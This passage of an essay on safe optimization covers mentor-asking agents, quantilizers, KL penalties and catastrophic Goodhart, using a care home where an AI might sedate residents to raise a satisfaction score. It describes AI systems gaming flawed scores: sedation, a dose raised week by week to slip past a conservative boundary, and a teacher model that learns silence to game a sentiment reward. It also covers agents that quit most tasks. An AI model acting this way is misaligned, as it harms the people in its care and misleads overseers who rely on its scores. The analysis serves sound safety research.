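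The guarantee takes effect very slowly. If n numbers describe a situation, the bound on the proportion of steps on which the agent asks a question shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the bound takes 64 times as many steps when n is 1, and about 4 trillion times as many when n is 10. Since this is only an upper bound, a real agent might become self-sufficient much sooner.

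A useful agent must get something done as well as avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to reward, showing that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's even if some mistakes are permanent. In its "Heaven or Hell" problem, one untried action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them in advance. The agent needs help because it can't recover from the wrong choice, and so can't learn by trial and error. Other researchers avoid the problem by assuming that every mistake is reversible or that the agent already knows a safe policy. Plaut and a co-author have also proved a guarantee for an agent that has no mentor but can fall back on a safe policy, such as doing nothing, though under stronger assumptions.

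### Noticing what is unfamiliar

In these proofs, the agent has a suitable measure of how similar two situations are. Finding one in practice can be difficult even in a video game. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and kept running to the right.

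They then let the agent ask an expert, which was a second agent trained on the new levels. Five methods had the agent ask when it seemed uncertain which action to take, and two others had it ask when a program detected unusual images or unusual internal states. All seven worked better than no help. But asking at random moments worked better than the five uncertainty methods and about as well as the two detectors. With the uncertainty methods, the agent mostly asked after it had already missed the coin, reached the right-hand wall and found nothing there.

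To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more systems on the new levels to decide when to request help. The system given the game's images requested help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The system given only the agent's internal state requested help less often when the coin was visible, and seemed to do so near ledges instead. This suggests that the agent had never learned to represent the coin, because running to the right had always been enough.

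In later experiments, Plaut and his collaborators found that a simple rule outperformed the sophisticated detectors: the agent should ask for help if it has spent a long time on a level without finishing it. This works in a game, where a wasted minute does no harm, but it doesn't help when the first mistake is permanent.

An AI trained on the manager's verdicts could miss a warning sign in the same way. If residents' answers alone predict her scores, the AI may never learn to represent whether the residents recognize their children, and it doesn't need to in order to learn her heuristic correctly.

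### Preserving what normally accompanies success

Armstrong gives an example in which novelty alone does not separate good actions from harmful ones. An AI meant to cure cancer has seen surgeons cut out tumours, along with a score for each operation based on how few cancer cells remain. It can copy the surgeons with a scalpel, remove the tumour more thoroughly with a laser, or dissolve the patient in acid. The scalpel is familiar but does no better than surgeons already do. The laser and the acid are both new, and both score higher, the acid because it leaves no cancer cells.

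Armstrong suggests that the AI should identify what else usually accompanies a high score. After successful operations, for example, patients tend to survive for years, thank the surgeon and pay more taxes. The AI can then seek a high score while keeping these features close to what is usual after a success. A patient can still go home and thank the surgeon after laser surgery, but not after being dissolved, so the AI can choose the laser without knowing which of these features people value.

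The AI will also preserve features of successful operations that people would rather lose. Patients who survive longer are more likely to develop dementia, so the AI might avoid reducing that risk. It might cause some pain because successful operations usually do, and remind patients to file their tax returns because survivors usually file them. If it tries to match every feature closely, it will go back to operating with a scalpel.

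Armstrong proposes asking people which features the AI may ignore or reduce, starting with small changes. The AI can then reduce pain, for example, but should stop when other normal signs of a good life begin to disappear. Being free of pain usually goes with having friends and things to do, but not if the patient is drugged at every moment.

In the care home, this could lead the AI to choose the therapy. Residents who say they are content have usually also been awake for most of the day, steady on their feet and able to recognize their families. Sedation breaks this pattern, but a good therapy might preserve most of it. Suppose the AI therefore treats the therapy as though it made up 5% of past practice. With the same penalty as before, it chooses the therapy for any λ between about 0.26 and 1.38.

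That range is wide, but it depends on a list of features that somebody has to choose or learn. The actors who pretend to be the residents' children would preserve everything on this list, but a treatment that reversed dementia might change so many features at once that the AI would reject it. Asking people about separate features helps because it is easier to judge whether residents should remember their children's names than to judge a whole new way of living.

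### When the safe option isn't safe

A surgeon who stops halfway through an operation because something looks strange may kill the patient. Following a familiar plan can also be dangerous. If a new infection spreads at shared meals, routine care could become the worst plan in the home, even though it makes up 90% of past practice. The AI therefore has to consider whether both the plan and the circumstances are familiar.

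Designers can reduce the danger by choosing a fallback for each setting in advance. For a car, this might be handing over to a human driver who is ready to take control. The strict instructions in Bonagiri and colleagues' experiment also told agents not to quit if they had a definitely safe action or could safely gather more information first. These measures handle emergencies that somebody foresaw. If every option is unfamiliar and waiting is harmful, the AI has to compare outcomes, and conservatism gives it no way to do so.

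### When the mentor makes the same mistake

The guarantees for asking a mentor only compare the agent with the mentor. If the manager would sedate the residents, an agent that also sedates them matches her perfectly. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to use AI there at all if no such person exists.

But asking the manager what she would do is much safer than asking her to approve a plan that the AI has found. In Plaut and colleagues' model, the mentor names her own action, chosen from the few options that occur to her, so it doesn't come from a search through a million plans that could select one that exploits her weaknesses. If the AI instead shows her its highest-scoring plan, she is in the position of Wen and colleagues' evaluators, who approved more wrong answers after training had selected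 for their approval. Being asked can also make her stop and think, and five minutes' thought would be enough for her to reject sedation.

The drawback is that the agent will find the therapy only if the mentor does. According to Plaut and colleagues, a 2019 result by Kosoy partly solves this problem. It shows that an agent can eventually do as well as possible, even with an imperfect mentor, if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The result assumes a finite number of hypotheses about the world. For it to apply in the care home, the manager would have to try the therapy herself now and then.

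### When a search finds the gaps

An AI that avoids plans classed as unfamiliar will still search the remaining plans for high scores. Arbital warns that a strong search may single out flaws in the definition of a conservative boundary, just as it finds flaws in a goal. For instance, the AI could raise each resident's dose slightly every week, so that no week looks very different from the one before but the whole ward is asleep after a year.

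Plaut and colleagues' algorithm defends well against this plan. It compares each situation with those in which the mentor has answered, and doesn't count the agent's own past actions as familiar. After enough small increases, the dose would be too far from any that she had approved, and the agent would have to ask. This still depends on a measure of distance that reflects what matters about the dose.

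Arbital also notes a more general advantage of staying near approved examples, which leaves a much smaller space to search and so probably fewer errors to find. Yu and colleagues' results fit this, since accuracy on the school problems fell only 1.5 points from its peak with the penalty. But the system was choosing among 512 answers from an ordinary language model that had not been trained to write answers that would both score well and look familiar to the predictor. A system trained that way would be a much harder test of the penalty.

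### When nothing is familiar enough

The objection on Arbital that a very cautious AI might never act, or that people would bypass its caution, applies here too, because every situation is new in some respect. A manager who gets forty questions a day from an AI may start answering yes without reading them, and an office whose AI quits most of its tasks may delete the instruction to quit.

A better agent may need to stop less often. In the quitting experiment, GPT-5 quit only 12% of the tasks under the strict instructions but scored almost as high for safety as Claude 4 Sonnet, which quit 72%. GPT-5 was also nearly twice as helpful. Presumably it found safe ways to do some of the tasks that other models could only abandon.

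People can also make more outcomes familiar. The home could try the new therapy on two residents for a month, with their consent, and stop if they did badly. Close observation by relatives and experienced nurses would provide some evidence that didn't come from the manager's rule. The therapy's share of past practice would no longer be zero, so the AI could consider it while staying cautious about everything else. Medicine introduces new treatments in roughly this way. Such trials work when harm shows up early and people can undo it. A month's trial would reveal much less about a drug that keeps a whole city content for life, especially if the people who took it judged the result.

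## Restricting the search to what people have experience of

A successful trial gives people experience of one more plan. A stricter remedy limits the AI to plans they already have experience of. Its designers give it a reference distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible action, usually based on how often people take it. The AI still prefers actions that score highly by people's criteria, but it never acts outside the distribution's support, which is the set of actions with a probability above zero. It also chooses partly at random, so that no rare action becomes much more likely than it was among people.

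Restricting the search to options people have experience of doesn't require another theory of V or a way to detect danger. It also treats overrated options the same way whether the AI has misunderstood people or people are themselves mistaken, so it is no less effective when the AI has learned their heuristics correctly.

### Choosing at random from the best tenth

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the best-known design of this kind, the quantilizer. It sorts the actions in the reference distribution by score, keeps the top fraction f, and picks one of those at random, with probability proportional to its share of the original distribution. The quantilizer imitates people when f = 1 and approaches a maximizer confined to the distribution's support as f approaches 0. MIRI's announcement of the design, *New paper* (2015), describes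 it as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

Suppose the care home's AI takes past practice as its reference distribution and sets f at 0.1. Heavy sedation (0.1% of practice) and attentive care (9.9%) together make up the top tenth, so the AI picks attentive care 99% of the time and sedation 1% of the time. The average worth to residents is 6.9, compared with 5.2 if the AI imitated past practice.

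The design comes with a guarantee that is easy to derive. Keeping only a fraction f of the distribution multiplies the probability of whatever remains by 1/f. If P(a) is an action's share in the reference distribution, the quantilizer's probability of choosing it, Q(a), is therefore at most P(a)/f. Let e(a) be the number of points by which the score overrates the action (zero if it doesn't), and let c be the average of e(a) under the reference distribution. Then

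average overestimate = Σ Q(a)e(a) ≤ Σ P(a)e(a)/f = c/f.

In the care home, the manager's rule overrates only sedation, by 110 points in one case in 1,000, so c is 0.11.

| Fraction f | Chance of sedation | Average H | Average V | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.1% | 5.3 | 5.2 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 8.0 | 6.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 8.2 | −2.8 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 10 | −100 | 110 |

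The overestimate equals c/f in every row because all of the error is in the score of the highest-scoring plan. Demski and Garrabrant derive the bound from this worst case.

Random choice protects the residents here because most of the top tenth is sound. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to drawing an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A maximizer might seek out the rotten one.

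Picking the best of ten random plans also makes sedation at most ten times as likely as it was in past practice, but that method gives the residents only 5.9 on average, because about a third of the time all ten plans are routine care. Taylor proved that a quantilizer gets the highest score possible for any given limit on how much more likely an action can become. She also proved that no other method has a better guarantee, since an adversary could put all the error on whichever action the method favoured most.

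If the manager knew c, she could choose f without knowing which plan was at fault. She would subtract 0.11/f from the average score for each f and choose the f with the highest result, which is 0.1. She had no such calculation for choosing the rarity penalty λ. *Another view of quantilizers* (Taylor, 2016) describes the design as the best response to an adversary who can distribute a fixed average amount of error however he likes.

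Whether this is the right adversary to plan for depends on what the score might leave out. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) distinguishes several cases. If hidden harms are unlimited but rare in ordinary practice, the quantilizer has the best guarantee. A maximizer with a rarity penalty has no guarantee, because it still picks a single action and nothing limits how bad that action is. If hidden harms are always small, such caution is less necessary. For example, if the manager's rule could never overrate a plan by more than 2 points, maximizing would guarantee a plan worth at least 8.

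Hidden benefits make the problem harder. Suppose in one case in 1,000, routine care saves a life in a way the questionnaire misses, so the care is worth 110 points more than its score. The manager's errors now cancel out on average. If she measured only the net error, she would take c to be 0 and think any f was safe. But a quantilizer with a small f drops routine care, along with its hidden benefit, and keeps the sedation. Carey concludes that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, and we know only their net average, only imitation comes with a guarantee. He thinks fully general, autonomous tasks are like this, because ordinary actions can have complicated effects far into the future.

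### Many ordinary choices

At f = 0.1, the AI has about a 63% chance of choosing sedation at least once in a hundred independent decisions, compared with about 10% for people. The guarantee still holds, since it only limits how much worse than people the AI can be.

The guarantee for single decisions fails when the harm comes from a combination of them, as with the sedative dose that rises week by week. Suppose a home's doctor raises a resident's sedative by one step in about half of all weeks, and otherwise lowers it or leaves it alone. If the weeks are independent, the chance of 20 increases in a row is about one in a million. An AI that quantilizes each week's decision with f = 0.5, using a rule that scores calmer residents higher, will raise the dose every week, so 20 increases in a row become certain.

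The AI could instead quantilize the whole 20-week course at once. With f = 0.5, the dangerous course would be at most twice as likely as before. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version of this for problems in which each action changes the situation the agent faces next. Its algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization in this setting.

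This protects the residents but leaves the AI with little freedom. If no sequence of 1,000 decisions may become more than ten times as likely, the AI can raise the probability of its preferred action by an average factor of only 1.0023 per decision. It could make larger increases for the few decisions that matter most, but it would have to act almost exactly like a person the rest of the time.

Scale creates a similar problem. A customer who withdraws her savings is doing something ordinary, but an AI that advised a million customers to do so on the same morning would cause a bank run. A reference distribution based on what individuals do won't show that so many simultaneous withdrawals are unusual.

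### Charging for departures from normal

Developers of language models commonly use a softer restriction. They let the model move away from its earlier behaviour but charge it for the distance, which they measure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(a) ln(Q(a)/P(a)).

P is the reference distribution and Q is the AI's own. The KL divergence of Q from P, measured in nats, is zero if the AI behaves exactly like the reference and infinite if the AI ever acts outside the reference's support. It also measures how much evidence an observer would get, on average, that the AI's actions came from the AI and not from the reference.

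The AI then maximizes its average score minus β times the divergence. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, give the standard solution, which in the care home's terms is

Q(a) ∝ P(a) × exp(H(a)/β).

If β is 1, the AI picks routine care 30% of the time, attentive care 65% and sedation 5%. The average worth is 1.8, compared with 5.19 for imitation. Lowering β to 0.5 reduces it to about −30. Raising β helps, but no value gives more than about 5.24, which is only slightly better than imitation.

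With β = 1, the AI's divergence from past practice is 1.1 nats. The quantilizer with f = 0.1 diverges more than twice as far, by 2.3 nats, yet it gives the residents 6.9. KL divergence averages over everything the AI does, so making sedation 49 times as likely adds little to the divergence if the AI still chooses sedation only 5% of the time. A quantilizer limits the increase in each action's probability separately.

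Other measures of distance can be worse. If a rule let the AI reassign a tenth of its choices, the AI would replace routine care with sedation in that entire tenth, and the average worth would fall to about −5.

### When huge scores are cheap

KL penalties are weakest when the errors have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores under the reference distribution are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence from that distribution arbitrarily close to zero. An AI following such a policy behaves normally almost all the time and very occasionally picks an option with an extremely high score.

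For example, suppose the chance that an option scores above x is 1/x³. Only one option in a billion scores above 1,000. An AI that picks such an option 1% of the time gains at least 10 points on average, with a divergence of about 0.15 nats. If it picks options that score above a million instead, it can get the same gain by doing so 0.001% of the time, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003 nats.

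If worth is light-tailed, such a small divergence from the reference can't change average worth much, and people gain almost nothing despite the record score. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. If worth had a heavy tail on its bad side, the same arithmetic would allow a tiny divergence to do enormous harm. If errors and worth are independent and both light-tailed, loosening the penalty keeps helping, as stronger selection did.

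The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that in ordinary training, score and divergence are more likely to both keep growing. They are more worried about a fixed cap on divergence. Once an AI gets most of its score from rare but extreme errors, it may gain more by making those errors even larger than by keeping its other answers good.

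Kwa and colleagues' tests of real reward models mostly pointed to light tails, though one model's scores for 30,000 random strings were ambiguous. The researchers also used a search algorithm to find texts that this model scored unusually highly. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. For this model at least, there seems to be no way to reach an enormous score with little KL divergence. That is reassuring about the theorem but has little bearing on the care home, where a KL penalty fails even though no score exceeds 10.

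### When the reference is a guess

Nobody has a record of what people would do in every situation, so designers usually have to train a model to predict it. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* observes that a natural way to build a quantilizer is to sample from such a model subject to a condition, such as a minimum score. The support then contains only what the model gives nonzero probability, but that may include things no person would do.

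Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* how an optimizer can exploit the difference between people and a model that predicts them. Suppose a flood reaches a care home for the first time. No manager would respond by locking the residents in their rooms, but a well-calibrated predictor with no data on floods might give that response a probability of 1 in 1,000. If locking the residents in scores highest, an AI can do it every time and diverge from the predictor by only 6.9 nats, even though its divergence from the managers is infinite because they would never do it.

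The main theorem concerns an ideal predictor that includes every computable hypothesis about people and gives more weight to shorter ones. One hypothesis is that people will behave as they always have. Another is that they will do so until some unprecedented event, and then do whatever maximizes the AI's score. This is absurd, but it fits all past behaviour equally well and takes only a little more computer code to describe. If the extra code is 20 bits long, the predictor must give the absurd hypothesis about a millionth of the weight it gives the sensible one. An AI can then switch to maximizing its score for a total penalty of about 14 nats, however long it continues.

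More data barely helps, because the penalty depends on how simply someone can describe an event that hasn't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that events with simple descriptions do stop being new, but extremely slowly. They compare this to the experience of self-driving car companies, which keep encountering new road conditions despite their enormous datasets.

Present systems are nothing like this ideal predictor, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment. Mixtral, a language model, played a student, and an AI trained from the same model played the teacher. The more positive another program judged the student's replies to be, the more reward the teacher earned. The teacher had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program rated each empty reply as neutral, worth half a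 point. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation.

Silence used up the teacher's budget mostly at the start. After a few silences, Mixtral itself predicted more, so continuing used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the teacher reached repeated silence only some of the time. A 10-nat budget is enough to make an event certain when the predictor gives it a 1 in 22,000 chance, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would respond to a student's remarks with repeated silence. In longer conversations, the 20-nat teacher was silent a larger share of the time, although its budget per word was smaller. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the untrained teacher above the 20-nat one 89% of the time.

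Silence is a mild failure, and the AI was maximizing a crude sentiment score rather than human criteria. But the experiment shows that an AI can use a small allowance to depart from the reference once, then follow a pattern that has become likely under the reference.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious predictor. It keeps a set of plausible models of the people it is imitating and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models gives it. Suppose two models of the manager give routine care 90% and 85%, attentive care 10% and 14%, and locking residents in 0% and 1%. The cautious predictor gives them 85%, 10% and 0%, and asks a person for help with the remaining 5% probability. As long as the true model of the manager is in the set, staying close to this predictor keeps the AI at least as close to the manager herself. The predictor also needs to ask less often over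 time. But nobody knows how to compute it efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to rely on a small collection of models where a catastrophe is possible.

Barla and colleagues tested a practical method that also uses the lowest of several estimates. They split a set of human preferences into parts, train a language model on each, and favour answers to which every model assigns a high probability. This improved on the standard method for language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. They rescale the resulting probabilities to add up to one, so the system always tries to give an answer. Finding one takes longer when the models disagree.

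Both methods guard against mistakes in learning about people, but neither would remove sedation from the care home's reference distribution, because managers have used it.

### What counts as experience

Whether the therapy's share of past practice is zero depends on how the therapy is described. Suppose it consists of singing, gardening and talking about old photographs, all of which nurses already do. The therapy is well inside the support if the distribution lists single activities, but outside it if the distribution lists whole daily programmes. The same is true of sedation. Described as "a tablet at bedtime", it happens every night in every home, but any practice is new if it is described in enough detail.

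Someone therefore has to decide which features make two actions similar. Armstrong's example of the laser and the acid shows why they can't decide this by counting past cases. A distribution over outcomes instead of actions would catch the bank run and the slowly rising dose, but it would depend on the AI's predictions, and outcomes are no easier than actions to describe at the right level of detail.

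Actions within human experience can also be seriously wrong. Institutions once sterilized disabled people by force, and the officials in charge approved. A reference distribution that included their records would give forced sterilization a nonzero probability, and a quantilizer using the officials' criteria could make it up to 1/f times as common. Cohen and colleagues ask only that the people in the reference avoid the specific outcomes we want to prevent. Designers can leave out such institutions without a complete account of V, but they can't exclude wrongs that nobody yet recognizes.

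The reference distribution also affects what kind of machine a quantilizer might build. Maximizing is often an effective way to reach a goal, so an AI that only wanted a good enough result might delegate the job to a maximizer. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation is highly unusual under its reference distribution. Demski and Garrabrant object that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own restraint when it improves itself or builds new agents. The two claims are compatible, but MIRI's gives little reassurance in a software company, where people routinely write optimizers.

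### How much optimization to allow

All of this assumes that somebody can choose f sensibly. Demski and Garrabrant ask where the trusted distribution comes from, how anyone would estimate c, and how to decide what risk is acceptable. They also worry that lowering f will seem to improve performance until the system suddenly fails. The care home's manager would see the same apparent improvement, with her average score rising from 5.3 to 10 as f falls from 1 to 0.001.

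Steiner has the opposite complaint. He grants that quantilizers avoid adversarial examples, but thinks this makes them poor optimizers. A random choice from the top 1% of human actions won't solve problems that people find very hard. Suppose researchers would find a good treatment for dementia once in a billion attempts. A quantilizer would need an f of about one in a billion to find it reliably. To keep the average overestimate to 1.1 points, mistakes as bad as sedation could then make up no more than one case in 100 billion.

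*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) replies to both complaints. The AI should know how reliable its criteria are and limit its optimization accordingly. One way to do this is to calculate f from a generalization bound, which is a limit on how wrong a model is likely to be on new cases of the same kind. Better criteria would then allow a smaller f, and nobody would have to choose f by intuition.

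In the care home, suppose experienced nurses check 1,000 random past cases and find no mistakes. There is a 37% chance of this even though one case in 1,000 involves sedation. Taken at face value, the result means that c is 0 and the AI may maximize. But, as with the manager's own check, the true failure rate could still be about 3 in 1,000. If no failure is worse than 110 points, c could be as high as 0.33. A manager who will accept an average overestimate of 1.1 should then set f at 0.33/1.1 = 0.3. This gives the residents 5.6, a modest improvement on imitation, even though nobody has discovered that sedation is a problem.

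The calculation needs a limit on how bad a single mistake can be, and it needs nurses who can judge V. A bound on the AI's error in predicting the manager's verdicts would help no more than the ensembles did, since faithful recovery would shrink it to zero. The bound from the nurses' checks covers only cases like those they checked, and people may change what they do once they know the score matters. In the discussion of Carey's essay, a reader gave the example of teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test results. If they all start teaching to the test, choosing at random from the teachers with good results no longer offers much protection.

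It is also unclear how to build such an AI. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* claims that it is easy to design training objectives that push an AI towards this kind of restraint. But one participant in a discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, called how to train a quantilizer an open problem. In 2019, Carey thought experiments were still needed to show how useful the design was.

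Where the score is too unreliable for even mild optimization, Carey suggests falling back on imitation, which would give us work of human quality faster, but not better judgement. That could still be very valuable. People invented every treatment now in use, so an AI that imitated good medical researchers at a thousand times their speed might well invent the therapy. Its research would stay within what people have experience of, since such researchers already propose new treatments, but the treatment itself would still need a trial.
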